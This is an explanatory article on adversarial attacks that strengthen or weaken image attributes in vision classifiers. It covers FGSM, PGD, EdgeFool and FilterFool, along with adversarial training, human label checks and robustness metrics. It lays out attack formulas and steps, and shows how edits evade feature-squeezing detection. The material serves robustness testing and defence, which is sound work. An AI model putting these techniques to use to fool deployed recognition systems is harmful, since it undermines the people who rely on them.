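# Attacks on vision models that strengthen or weaken image attributes, and how to train against them

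## What it means to strengthen or weaken an image attribute

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "zebra" or "horse". Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which learn from labelled pictures. A small, deliberate change to a picture can make such a network return the wrong label, often without a person noticing anything unusual. Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial example.

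Some of these changes act on an attribute, which is a property of an image that can be stronger or weaker, such as contrast, fine texture, or the presence of eyeglasses on a face. Enhancement strengthens a chosen attribute, and selective degradation weakens or removes one while leaving the rest of the image unchanged. Either can make a network give the wrong answer. Whether an edit strengthens or weakens an attribute doesn't determine how it changes the network's scores, so anyone who wants to test for this weakness or train against it has to know how the network gets from pixels to a label.

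### From pixels to a label

A network receives an image as a list of numbers, one per pixel for a greyscale picture and three per pixel for colour. The list passes through a series of layers, each of which multiplies its input by learned weights, adds learned constants and applies a simple non-linear function. The patterns of activity in the intermediate layers are the network's internal features. One feature might respond to a curved stroke and another to a striped texture. The last layer gives every class a raw score, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one, and the class with the highest probability becomes the label. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) uses Z(x) for the logits of an image x, so the probabilities are softmax(Z(x)).

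A network's internal features need not match anything people have a word for. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) collected the images that most strongly activated a single unit, and those that most strongly activated random mixtures of units. Both sets of images looked equally coherent by eye. The test was informal, but it suggests that a nameable attribute such as stripes may be spread over many units, and that no single unit controls it.

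### What the attacker knows and wants

The US standards agency NIST (2025) defines adversarial examples as test samples modified to change a model's predictions to ones the attacker chooses, while staying similar to the originals. They are used in evasion attacks, which target a model after training, unlike poisoning attacks, which tamper with the training itself.

In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its architecture and training data. Few real attackers know this much, but NIST explains that researchers study this case to test a system against the worst adversary it could face. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the system's internals but may be able to submit images and see the outputs. *Adversarial Attacks of Vision Tasks in the Past 10 Years* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), however, classifies attacks that query the model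 as "gray-box" and reserves "black-box" for those that learn nothing from it directly. A reported black-box success rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which definition applies.

An attacker who can't inspect the target model can still build the image on a surrogate model that he can inspect, and hope that it also fools the target. Szegedy and colleagues found that this often works, but unevenly. Among six small networks trained on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, images made to defeat one network produced error rates between 2% and 87.1% on the others.

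Attacks also differ in their goals. A targeted attack must produce a label the attacker picked in advance, while an untargeted attack is easier because any wrong label counts as success.

### Gradients, limits and the standard attacks

Attackers find harmful changes to an image x with the loss, L(θ, x, y), the same measure of error that engineers use in training. The loss grows as a network with weights θ gives less probability to the image's correct label y. Its gradient with respect to the image shows whether slightly increasing each pixel value would raise or lower the loss, and how steeply. Training adjusts the weights, but an attack keeps them fixed and adjusts the image instead.

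The fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, does this in one step. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed it:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y))$$

The attack moves every pixel value by the same small amount ε, up or down, whichever raises the loss. With ε at 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, one MNIST network misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. Random noise is far less harmful. When Szegedy and colleagues added so much noise that people could hardly read the digits, their network still classified about half of them correctly. Adversarial changes about one-sixteenth as large made it misclassify all of them.

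The amount ε is a limit on the norm, a measure of the size of the change. The three common norms are L∞, the largest change to any single pixel value; L2, the straight-line distance between the original and altered images; and L0, the number of pixels that differ. A norm-bounded attack may change the pixels in any way that keeps the norm within ε. Carlini and Wagner caution that none of these norms perfectly measures how similar two images look to a person.

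Projected gradient descent, or PGD, repeats the FGSM step with a smaller step size α, and after each step brings the image back inside the limit:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\left(x^{t} + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y))\right)$$

Here S is the set of allowed changes and Π moves the image to the nearest allowed point. PGD can follow a curved loss surface, whereas FGSM takes a single step from the starting point. PGD could still get stuck on a poor local peak. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, checked this by starting PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. This is decent evidence that gradient-based attacks will seldom do much better, though it cannot rule out an isolated peak that gradients do not lead to.

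### Training against the worst case

The same authors express adversarial training, which trains a model on the worst altered images that can be found within a stated limit, as one formula:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \underset{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}{\text{average}}\; \Big[\, \max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}}\; L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \,\Big]$$

For an image x with label y, the attack finds the allowed change δ that makes the loss largest, which is the inner maximum. Training is the outer minimum. It finds the weights θ that minimize the average of these worst losses over the distribution D from which the images come.

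The inner search matters because training on random changes gives little protection. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one network on FGSM examples and others on random noise of the same maximum size. Training on FGSM examples cut the error rate on such examples from 89.4% to 17.9%, while the noise-trained networks still had error rates of 86.2% and 90.4% on them. FGSM is a weak, one-step attack. Mądry and colleagues used PGD in the inner loop, and their best network for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, kept 46% accuracy under the strongest attacks they tried.

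Any guarantee from the formula covers only the changes in S, so most of the difficulty with attribute attacks is choosing S. If the loss is small for every change in S, none of those changes fools the network, but a change outside S may. A pair of eyeglasses alters some pixels by far more than a typical L∞ limit permits, so training within that limit gives no guarantee about eyeglasses. Mądry and colleagues used L∞ limits throughout and left richer notions of visual similarity to later research.

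### Three places to make the change

The most direct way to strengthen or weaken an attribute is to edit the image itself. An attacker can sharpen or blur it, shift its colours or alter selected pixels, and anyone can compare the result with the original.

An attacker can also edit attributes with a generative model, which draws pictures from a set of numbers. Some of those numbers, or combinations of them, control attributes that people can name, such as a smile or eyeglasses. The attacker changes them and the model redraws the picture. Even if the edit barely changes the picture's meaning, the total pixel change may be large, since a redrawn face can differ a little almost everywhere. The edit may also change other attributes.

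The last place to change an attribute is inside the classifier, among its internal features. A researcher with white-box access can raise or lower a feature's activity directly, or search for a picture that produces the desired activity. Only the search yields something that an outside attacker could submit. Direct changes are used mainly for analysis and training, and early results on them conflict. Szegedy and colleagues improved a small MNIST network only when they generated adversarial changes at the output of each layer, and changes to the higher layers seemed to help most. Goodfellow and colleagues usually got better results by altering the input. When they altered hidden layers whose activity had no upper bound, the networks learned to produce very large activity, which made the added change small by comparison. Limiting the size of a change to internal features therefore does little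 unless the scale of those features is also fixed.

### The direction of an edit and its effect

Enhancement and degradation describe changes to the picture, while suppression and promotion describe changes to the model's scores. Suppression lowers the evidence for the correct answer, and promotion raises the evidence for a wrong one. Either change to the picture can cause either change to the scores, because a network's weights can be positive or negative. For example, sharpening an edge can suppress the right answer if the network has learned to lower that class's score when edges are crisp. Blurring can promote a wrong answer if the training pictures of the wrong class were mostly smooth.

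An invented example shows how the effects combine. Suppose that a classifier with only two classes adds up three attributes:

- zebra score = 3 × stripes + 1 × mane
- horse score = 2 × mane + 1 × grass

The picture shows a zebra, with stripes at 0.8, mane at 0.9 and grass at 0.5. The table follows two edits to it.

| Edit | Zebra score | Horse score | Zebra probability | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
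| None | 3.3 | 2.3 | 73% | zebra |
| Stripes cut to 0.6 | 2.7 | 2.3 | 60% | zebra |
| Grass raised to 1.0 | 3.3 | 2.8 | 62% | zebra |
| Both | 2.7 | 2.8 | 48% | horse |

Fading the stripes is a degradation that works by suppression, and brightening the grass is an enhancement that works by promotion. Together they change the label, but neither does alone, so a tester who tried them one at a time would call this classifier robust.

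The mane is an awkward case because it contributes to both scores. Raising it from 0.9 to 1.0 lifts the zebra score to 3.4 and the horse score to 2.5. The score for zebra, the right answer, has grown, but its lead over horse has shrunk from 1.0 to 0.9.

The probability column hides all this. When only the grass changes, the zebra probability drops from 73% to 62% although the zebra score has not moved, since probabilities must add up to one and a gain for one class is a loss for the rest. Telling suppression from promotion therefore requires the logits. An attacker has no need to tell them apart. The objective that Carlini and Wagner settled on for a target class t is

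$$f(x') = \max\left(\max_{i \neq t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t,\; -\kappa\right)$$

The search lowers this quantity until the target's logit exceeds every other logit by the margin κ. Raising the target's logit lowers the quantity as much as reducing the highest other logit by the same amount.

Attacks on real networks both suppress the original label and promote the target label. In *Interpreting Adversarial Examples by Activation Promotion and Suppression*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2019) divided finished adversarial images into grids, undid the change in one grid region at a time and recorded how the logits for both labels moved. They sorted the regions by the ratio of promotion to suppression. In a picture of a Japanese spaniel altered to pass as a bullfrog, the changes over the dog's face mainly suppressed "spaniel", while changes in the region most tied to "bullfrog" mainly promoted that label.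 In a badger altered to pass as a computer, most of the changes worked by promotion. In a non-linear network, however, the effects of the separate regions may not add up to the effect of the whole change.

Researchers disagree about how well a linear example such as the zebra represents a real network. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks are vulnerable because they behave almost linearly. If a linear score has n inputs with weights of average size m, moving every input by ε in the harmful direction shifts the score by ε × m × n. The total shift therefore grows with the size of the picture, even though the limit on each pixel stays the same. A colour picture of 299 by 299 pixels has about 268,000 values to push, so each push can be tiny. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) provides evidence against this explanation, as it found that networks were markedly less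 linear along the FGSM direction than along a random one. But when Carlini and Wagner moved step by step from original images to their adversarial versions, the target's logit rose almost in a straight line, with a correlation above 0.9. Both findings can be true, because a path made of many short, slightly bent pieces can still run straight overall. Zhang and colleagues regard the cause of adversarial examples as an open question. Other explanations focus on what networks learn, including non-robust features, which help on ordinary images but can be reversed by a very small change. The zebra example is still a fair guide to how small pushes accumulate, though it does not capture the detailed shape of a trained network well.

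### From whole-image noise to chosen pixels

The first attacks on deep networks did not target image attributes. Szegedy and colleagues, who introduced the term "adversarial examples", searched for the smallest L2 change that would give an image a chosen wrong label, and found one for every sample they tried. FGSM replaced that slow search with a single gradient computation. Both methods could spread faint changes over the whole image. In *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) instead changed a few selected pixels. Their saliency-map attack estimates how changing each pixel would affect the target class's score and the summed scores of all other classes. It then picks pixels that raise the target score and lower the sum, changes them, and repeats. In practice, the attack picks pixels in pairs because hardly any single pixel meets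 both conditions.

Papernot and colleagues built one map for raising pixel values and another for lowering them, making their work an early test of whether the direction of an edit matters when the intended effect is the same. Raising pixels reached the target label in 97.1% of 270,000 attempts on MNIST digits, and successful attempts changed about 32 of the 784 pixels on average. Lowering pixels reached it in 64.7% of 9,000 attempts. They attribute the lower rate to the loss of information when pixels are removed, which makes it harder for the network to give any confident answer, right or wrong. The dataset may also explain part of the gap, because most of an MNIST image is background already at zero, so an attack that can only lower values can change little outside the strokes of the digit. The result does not show that enhancement works better than degradation on photographs, where most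 pixels can move either way.

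## Setting limits and measures for the test

The result of a test depends heavily on choices the tester makes before running any attack: which attributes to change, how much each may change, how much access the attacker has, and whether the attacker may combine edits. For example, an attack that can only darken pixels can change little in a picture that is already mostly black. Similarly, a model may cope well with reduced contrast in a foggy scene because there was hardly any contrast to remove.

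### Attributes, ranges and access

Brightness, contrast, saturation and sharpness can each go up or down, so each needs a lower and an upper limit. For example, a tester might let contrast vary between 0.7 and 1.3 times its original value. Reporting the two directions separately is useful because an average over both would hide a model that fails only on faded pictures.

Hue is a position on the colour wheel, usually given as an angle, and a full turn of 360 degrees brings back the original colours. A hue shift can be large or small, but it is neither an enhancement nor a degradation. Its limit is an angle, such as 20 degrees either way. Eyeglasses hardly fit on a scale, so the tester has to specify which frames count and whether anything else in the face may change with them.

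Access to the model's internals matters less for attacks on a single attribute than for attacks on pixels. A white-box tester can follow the gradient of the loss with respect to the contrast setting, just as PGD follows it with respect to the pixels. But trying 50 contrast settings will usually come close to the worst one, and that requires only the model's outputs. Combinations are much harder to cover because five attributes with 20 settings each give 3.2 million versions of every picture. The tester therefore has to search for the worst combination, and a weak search will make the model look more robust than it is.

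Leaving out combinations of edits is risky, because two edits together can change a label that neither changes alone, as with the zebra in the previous section. The order of the edits can also matter. For example, brightening a picture until its highlights turn pure white and then lowering the contrast destroys detail that might survive if the contrast were lowered first. Training against composite attacks on colour and brightness must also account for order.

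### Why a pixel limit fits these edits badly

Suppose a tester brightens a 224-by-224 colour picture by adding 0.1 to each of its 150,528 pixel values, which are on a scale from 0 to 1. The L∞ change is 0.1, more than three times the 8/255 that researchers commonly allow on CIFAR-10, and the L2 change is about 39. Most people would see the same picture, slightly brighter.

By comparison, *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) includes an example in which a pineapple replaces the goldfinch in a photograph, with an L2 change of only 19. The comparison is rough, because L2 grows with the size of the picture, but it shows that a limit loose enough to allow the harmless brightening would also allow an attacker to replace the bird with a fruit.

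A better formula for distance can't fully solve this. Tramèr and colleagues call a distance aligned with human judgement if every picture lies closer to all pictures of its own class than to any picture of another class. With such a distance, anyone could label every new picture correctly by copying the label of its nearest labelled neighbour. Finding an aligned distance is therefore as hard as solving the whole classification task.

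Researchers have tried measures closer to perception. Zhang and colleagues list SSIM, which compares local structure in two pictures, and LPIPS, which compares the internal features a network computes from them. Dai (2026), in *Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks in Images*, still considers how to define and measure imperceptibility an open question. For an attribute test, it makes sense to set limits in the attribute's own units and then have people check that the object is still the same thing.

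### When the edit changes the correct label

If a tester fades a zebra's stripes completely, most people would call the animal a white horse. A model that classifies it as a horse has made no mistake, and counting the picture as a successful attack makes the model look weaker than it is. This error is especially likely with selective degradation, because the attribute whose removal most lowers a model's accuracy may well be the one that defines the object.

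*SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) turns this into a formal condition. The original picture must have exactly one correct label, and the model must predict it. The edit must then change the model's label but not the label that people most often give. Without the requirements on the original, an attacker could claim success by leaving a misclassified picture unchanged, or by pushing the model from one valid label to another.

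Their definition also requires that people rate the altered pictures about as real as the untouched ones. Whether a test needs this depends on the threat. For example, someone who wears eyeglasses to get past a face-recognition camera doesn't need them to be invisible. Any claim that an edit made the model err, however, requires that the edit leave the correct label unchanged.

Tramèr and colleagues distinguish two kinds of adversarial example. In the familiar, sensitivity-based kind, the model's answer changes although the true label stays the same. In the invariance-based kind, which is easier to miss, the true label changes but the model's answer stays the same. In one of their examples, altering 20 pixels turns a handwritten 3 into a 5, but an overly invariant model still answers "3". A model that still answers "zebra" when the stripes are gone makes the same kind of mistake.

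Training against one error can cause the other. Let O(x) be the label that people would give to an image x with correct label y, and let ⊥ mean that they recognize nothing in it. The smallest change that gives the image a different true label has size

$$\varepsilon^*(x) = \min\{\|\Delta\| : O(x+\Delta) \notin \{y, \bot\}\}$$

If the training limit ε is below ε\*, the model may still be fooled by harmless changes larger than ε. If ε is above ε\*, training pushes the model to keep its old answer on some pictures that now show something else. Where the norm doesn't match human judgement, every choice of ε leads to at least one of these problems.

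Tramèr and colleagues tested this on MNIST. For each digit, their program took images of other digits, rotated and shifted them slightly, and used the closest match to guide the change. One of the researchers also edited 50 digits by hand. Forty people then labelled 100 digits each, half of them unmodified. An altered digit counted as a success if at least 70% of the people agreed on a new label.

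| Change to the digit | Share of digits that got a new label from people |
|---|---|
| Few pixels (L0), automated | 55% |
| L∞ limit 0.3, automated | 21% |
| L∞ limit 0.3, by hand | 26% |
| L∞ limit 0.4, automated | 37% |
| L∞ limit 0.4, by hand | 88% |

Even a model with a mathematical guarantee can mislabel these examples. One model was proven to keep the original label on at least 87% of test digits under any L∞ change up to 0.4. On the 100 automated examples at that limit, it kept the original label 96% of the time, but its labels matched people's only 63% of the time. On the hand-made examples, they matched 12% of the time. The proof is correct, but it only guarantees that the label stays the same, and the changes had made the original label wrong for many of these digits.

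Adversarial training reduced agreement with people on the digits they relabelled after L∞ changes of 0.3. An ordinary network agreed with them in 33% of cases, while a network adversarially trained at that limit never did. The ordinary test set doesn't reveal this fault because MNIST digits are centred and cleaned up, so even a crude cue such as the number of bright pixels predicts an "8" fairly well and persists through large changes. Adding small rotations and shifts during training brought the models closer to human judgement, but those trained against large changes still did worse than the undefended network.

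*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) reports the same problem on CIFAR-10 at the standard limit of 8/255, so it is not specific to MNIST or to a limit as loose as 0.4. The paper's best model misclassified 2,629 of 10,000 test images under attack. Three people and the language model GPT-4 labelled those images, and the researchers accepted an image as valid if two of the four labelled it correctly or one person did so with high confidence. By this test, 727 of the images no longer fitted their labels. For 39% of those 727, most of the people chose the same wrong label as the model.

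Leaving out the invalid images raised the model's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%. The exact figure is uncertain because all three people belonged to the research team. The check also covered only images that had fooled the model, so it could find false failures but not invariance errors. Still, it shows that a standard norm limit does not guarantee that an image keeps its label, and a tester who edits attributes by much larger amounts has even less reason to assume that labels stay the same.

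### Asking people

The question that people answer determines what a human check can establish. Fazlija and colleagues designed theirs to test whether people notice an edit. Participants must first read five colour-blindness images correctly, because colour-blind people would miss many colour edits, and then pick out the altered picture in at least five of six pairs. Those who pass rate 50 untouched and 50 altered pictures on a five-point scale from −2, "definitely modified", to +2, "definitely real".

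Six attention checks are mixed in. Three are badly corrupted pictures, and three contain a written instruction to choose a particular answer. The researchers exclude anyone who fails two or more.

Fazlija and colleagues also replaced the ordinary significance test with an equivalence test, which requires evidence that the average ratings of real and altered pictures lie within 0.2 points of each other. Failing to find a difference with a significance test proves little, because a study with too few people would nearly always fail to find one.

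All six attacks failed by a wide margin in a study with 346 participants. Pictures from the least noticeable attack, which uses an image-generating model, had an average rating of −0.52, against 0.59 for real pictures, and they fooled the target network only 8% of the time. An attack that recolours regions fooled the network on 92% of images, but people rated its pictures −1.69. The target network was adversarially trained, which may have forced the attacks to make cruder edits than an ordinary network would have required.

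Automated measures were a poor substitute for people. A ranking that combined eight of them put the recolouring attack first and the least noticeable attack second from last. Rating a full set of images with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, would cost about $5, compared with about £215 for a human study. GPT-4o recognized most of the altered pictures from four attacks, but only 29% of those from the least noticeable one. It can therefore filter out obvious edits cheaply, but it can't confirm that an edit is subtle.

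These ratings don't show whether an edit preserved the label, because participants judged whether a picture looked modified and did not name the object. A 2021 competition on the TianChi platform assessed both meaning and quality. *Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet Competition* (Chen, Mao and colleagues, 2021) reports that contestants could make large, visible changes as long as people still saw the same object. The organizers chose 15,000 photographs that the target models classified correctly, 15 from each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, and divided them equally among three stages.

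A computer scored the first two stages. It multiplied the attack success rate by a measure of how natural the whole set of pictures looked and by a score based on LPIPS, which stopped contestants from submitting unrelated pictures that were already known to fool models. In the final stage, five people compared each successful picture with its original. A majority vote decided whether the meaning had changed, and the average of their five quality marks set the picture's value:

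$$\text{final score} = \sum_{\text{successful pictures}} S_s \times \frac{S_q}{5}$$

Here S<sub>s</sub> is 1 if the meaning survived and 0 if it didn't, and S<sub>q</sub> is the average quality mark. The published quality scale runs from 1 (best) to 5 (worst), but the formula gives more points for higher marks, so the organizers presumably reversed the scale when scoring.

The scoring affected which teams did well. The runner-up had the lowest success rate of the top five teams in both earlier stages, at 46% and 76%, but scored 2,114 out of a possible 5,000 in the final because its pictures looked good. The winner scored 2,210. Although the contest was meant for unrestricted attacks, the winning team used an L∞ attack and looked for the smallest limit, between 4 and 64 on a scale of 255, that seemed likely to fool the target.

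The final round had one weakness as a test of label preservation, because people saw each altered picture beside its original. Someone who sees the original knows what to look for, and may recognize an object that nobody would identify in the altered picture alone. The people in the MNIST study labelled each digit on its own, which is a stricter check. For an attribute test, the safest design is to show altered and unaltered pictures in random order, leave out the originals of the altered ones, and set the required level of agreement in advance. Pictures that people can't agree on should be counted separately, because they are not evidence for or against the model.

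### Counting successes and failures

Robust accuracy is the share of all test images that the model still classifies correctly after the attack. Attack success rate is the share of originally correct answers that the attack makes wrong. The two measures can rank models differently, as this invented example shows.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Test images | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Correct before the attack | 800 | 950 |
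| Turned wrong by the attack | 200 | 300 |
| Still correct | 600 | 650 |
| Robust accuracy | 60% | 65% |
| Attack success rate | 25% | 32% |

Model B gives more correct answers under attack, but a larger share of its originally correct answers become wrong. Someone choosing a model would probably care more about robust accuracy, while someone comparing attacks would look at the success rate. Also reporting accuracy before the attack lets readers convert one measure into the other.

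Suppose people find that 40 of the 200 successes against Model A changed the correct label. Removing those pictures lowers the success rate to 160 out of 760, or 21%, and raises robust accuracy to 600 out of 960, or 62.5%. Chen and colleagues divided successes by all test images, which matches the definition above only because the target models had classified every original correctly.

Transfer rate is the share of adversarial examples made on one model that also fool another. If 50 of the 200 pictures that fooled Model A also fool Model B, the transfer rate is 25%, but those 50 are only about 6% of the 800 pictures the attacker tried to alter. The test should include only pictures that Model B classified correctly before the edit, or its ordinary mistakes will count as transfer.

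All these numbers depend on the strength of the attack. AutoAttack reduces this problem for norm-bounded tests by running a fixed set of four strong attacks and counting an image as robust only if it survives all of them. Zhang and colleagues describe two of these attacks. APGD is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, and FAB looks for altered images close to the boundary between two classes. Another attack in the set uses only the model's outputs, which helps expose gradient masking, where a model seems robust because its gradients give an attacker little useful direction. Bartoldson and colleagues note that a 40-step PGD attack needs much less computation than AutoAttack and gives accuracies about one percentage point higher.

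AutoAttack cannot measure robustness to eyeglasses or a large colour shift, because it searches only within a norm limit. An attribute test can still follow AutoAttack in counting an image as robust only if the model classifies it correctly after every edit tried. Averaging over edits would instead measure how well the model performs on a randomly chosen edit.

### Telling suppression from promotion

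A success rate shows that an attack worked but not how. The region-by-region test that Xu and colleagues applied to the spaniel and the badger measures this with a ratio. Let δ<sub>i</sub> be the change in region i of an adversarial image x′, with true class t<sub>0</sub> and target class t. Undoing that change gives a recovery d<sub>0</sub> in the true logit and a fall d<sub>t</sub> in the target logit:

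$$d_0 = \max\{Z(x'-\delta_i)_{t_0} - Z(x')_{t_0},\; \xi\}$$

$$d_t = \max\{Z(x')_{t} - Z(x'-\delta_i)_{t},\; \xi\}$$

$$r = \log_2\left(\frac{d_t}{d_0}\right)$$

The small positive number ξ replaces zero and negative values so that the logarithm is defined. The change in a region is suppression-dominated if the ratio r is below −1, promotion-dominated if r is above 1, and balanced in between. Because the logarithm has base 2, one effect dominates when it is more than twice the other.

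| Fall in target logit (d<sub>t</sub>) | Recovery in true logit (d<sub>0</sub>) | r | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 2.00 | promotion-dominated |
| 1 | 3 | −1.58 | suppression-dominated |
| 3 | 2 | 0.58 | balanced |

The ratio alone can make a region with no effect look balanced. If removing the change in a region affects neither logit, both values equal ξ and r is 0. Such regions can be identified by their low sum d<sub>0</sub> + d<sub>t</sub>, which Xu and colleagues use as a sensitivity score. Their pictures of the results show only the regions with the highest scores.

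They tested this score on 5,000 adversarial images from ImageNet, using four norm-bounded attacks and two networks, ResNet-v2-101 and Inception-v3. Regions that the attack changed more tended to have higher scores. The link was weakest for an iterated form of FGSM, which changes nearly every pixel, and strongest for an attack that concentrates its changes in a few blocks.

Restricting the attacks to high-scoring regions tested the score more directly. For Carlini and Wagner's attack on the ResNet, this cut the number of altered colour values from about 268,000 to 21,000. The attack still always succeeded, and its L2 size barely grew, from 0.697 to 0.727. The score therefore finds the parts of a perturbation that matter, although this doesn't test whether −1 and 1 are the right cut-offs for the ratio.

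Xu and colleagues also compared the regions with class activation maps, which are heat maps of how strongly each part of a picture supports a given class. As with the spaniel, suppression tended to fall where the original picture supported the true class, and promotion where the altered picture supported the target. Where the two areas overlapped, suppression and promotion were often balanced. They supported this pattern with example pictures rather than a count over the whole set. In one example, an attack turned "flatworm" into "knot". When they confined it to the area that supported "flatworm", the largest distortion in any region rose from 0.25 to 1.2, presumably because the attack could no longer promote "knot" where that worked best.

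The researchers examined the network's internal units with network dissection, which checks whether the part of a picture that activates a unit overlaps with a labelled concept such as a colour, an object or a scene. In ResNet-152, the units that reacted most to a PGD attack matched concepts better than randomly chosen units did, with p below 0.05 in most comparisons. The link was stronger in deeper layers. When an attack changed the network's prediction from airliner to seashore, units associated with aeroplanes responded less and units associated with beaches responded more. But a unit needed an overlap of only 0.04 out of 1 to count as a concept detector, so the concept labels describe the units only loosely.

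All of this evidence comes from older convolutional networks and norm-bounded attacks, and the method does not transfer directly to attribute edits. Undoing a colour shift in one small square leaves a visible patch, and the logits may change because of the patch rather than the missing edit. It would be more natural to undo one attribute at a time across the whole image. The arithmetic is the same, but Xu and colleagues did not test this version.

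In the earlier zebra example with both edits in place, restoring the stripes would raise the zebra score by 0.6, and returning the grass to normal would lower the horse score by 0.5. With a real network, the tester should also undo the edits in pairs to see whether the combined effect equals the sum of the separate effects.

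## Strengthening detail, colour and light in the picture

An attacker can make a classifier err with ordinary photo edits, such as sharpening texture, shifting colours or brightening shadows, by choosing each setting for its effect on the classifier's scores. These attacks differ most in how many values the attacker can choose. A single hue shift has only one, whereas a neural network that redraws fine detail can change every pixel separately. An attacker using such a network can hide ordinary adversarial noise in what looks like sharpening, so a tester has to check whether the enhancement itself caused the error.

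### Sharpening detail with EdgeFool

Shamsabadi, Oh and Cavallaro (2020), in *EdgeFool*, describe an attack that exaggerates fine detail. It works on one picture at a time:

1. A standard smoothing filter flattens the picture's texture but keeps its strong edges. The result, I<sub>g</sub>, serves as a reference.
2. A small neural network produces its own smooth version, I<sub>s</sub>. Subtracting this from the original picture leaves the detail.
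3. The attack strengthens the detail in the lightness of the picture, leaves the colours alone, and puts the parts back together as I′.
4. The target classifier scores I′, and the attack adjusts the small network's weights to lower a combined loss.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until the label changes and the smooth version is close enough to the reference.

The combined loss, for a picture that the classifier originally labelled y, is

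$$\mathcal{L} = 10\,\|I_s - I_g\|^2 + \left(Z(I')_y - \max_{i \neq y} Z(I')_i\right)$$

The first term is the enhancement loss, which keeps the smooth part close to the reference so that the remainder is real detail. The term in brackets, which resembles Carlini and Wagner's objective, is the original label's score minus the highest score among the other labels. It becomes negative once the predicted label changes.

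An S-shaped curve strengthens the detail. For a detail of size d, on a lightness scale from 0 to 100, the new size is

$$d' = 100\left(\frac{1}{1+e^{-15d/100}} - \frac{1}{2}\right)$$

A faint detail of 2 units becomes 7.4, a strong one of 20 becomes 45, and no detail can exceed 50. A gentler version of the curve adjusts the smooth part. The published formula, taken literally, would shrink that part's contrast to about a quarter. The code presumably rescales it, but anyone rebuilding the attack would need to check.

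The small network can add a noise pattern that the original picture didn't contain, because the attack may stop once the enhancement loss is below 0.0005. If this loss is an average over pixel values between 0 and 1, as is usual, the smooth version can still differ from the reference by about 0.022 per value. Strengthening the detail roughly triples that difference, to 0.06 or more, about twice the common L∞ limit of 8/255.

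Shamsabadi and colleagues attacked three classifiers, ResNet-50, ResNet-18 and AlexNet. The two ResNets share a design but have 50 and 18 layers, while AlexNet is an older, less accurate network from 2012. The test images were 3,000 photographs from ImageNet and 3,000 from Private-Places365, which covers 60 privacy-sensitive types of scene. Pictures altered to fool ResNet-50 did so more than 99% of the time, and 52% of them also fooled AlexNet. Carlini and Wagner's attack fooled ResNet-18 just as reliably, but only 4% of the resulting pictures fooled ResNet-50 and 2% fooled AlexNet.

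One competing attack, listed as SemanticAdv, transferred better, fooling ResNet-50 on 93% of pictures and AlexNet on 71%. Several papers use that name for different methods. Here it means Hosseini and Poovendran's 2018 attack, which shifts hue and saturation at random, not the method that edits facial attributes with a generative model.

The researchers also tried to detect the altered pictures with feature squeezing. This defence simplifies a picture by allowing fewer levels per colour or replacing each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood. It flags the picture if the classifier's probabilities then change a lot. The researchers set the threshold so that 5% of untouched pictures would trigger a false alarm. The table gives the share of ImageNet pictures flagged when the target was ResNet-50.

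| Attack | 16 levels per colour | 2×2 median | 3×3 median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner | 99% | 99% | 92% |
| Hue and saturation shift | 11% | 14% | 9% |
| EdgeFool | 4% | 32% | 13% |

Reducing the colour levels flags EdgeFool images no more often than untouched ones. The median filter does better because it smooths away some of the added detail, but it doesn't remove a uniform hue shift.

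### When an enhancement is really noise

Many of EdgeFool's successful attacks only changed the label to a similar one. Shamsabadi, Oh and Cavallaro (2020), in *Semantically Adversarial Learnable Filters*, retested it on ImageNet, which has 130 labels for dogs. After the attack, ResNet-50 assigned 351 of 390 dog pictures to another breed, which would matter little to a system that only needs to recognize a dog. Its five highest-scoring labels still included the correct one for 84% of all pictures, compared with 91% before the attack.

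Their new attack, FilterFool, therefore tries to push the label out of its whole group. It sorts ImageNet's 1,000 labels into 11 groups, such as dogs, birds and vehicles. If G is the group of the original label, the attack lowers

$$\sum_{i \in G} \max(Z(I')_i, 0) - \max_{i \notin G} Z(I')_i$$

The sum suppresses every label with a positive logit in the group, and the other term promotes the strongest label outside the group. With a detail filter, FilterFool moved ResNet-50's answer to another group on every picture, while EdgeFool did so on 37%. The correct label stayed in the top five for fewer than 3% of pictures. These larger errors transferred poorly to other models. Only 22% of the pictures moved ResNet-18's answer to another group, and 29% moved AlexNet's.

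FilterFool can imitate several kinds of filter. A log filter brightens dark areas and compresses bright ones. Gamma correction raises each pixel value to the power 1/γ, so a γ of 0.5 darkens a mid-grey of 0.5 to 0.25. A small network proposes a change δ to the picture, and a second loss keeps δ close to δ<sub>e</sub>, the change that the plain filter would make:

$$\|\delta-\delta_e\|^2 + 0.01\left(1-\text{SSIM}(\delta,\delta_e)\right)$$

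Each version has a plain filter to compare it with, so a tester can separate the effect of the enhancement from that of anything hidden in it. The plain log filter changed ResNet-50's answer on 6% of pictures. FilterFool's version changed it on 100%, although both sets of pictures had the same SSIM similarity to the originals, 0.97. Nearly all the harm therefore came from the small difference between the two versions.

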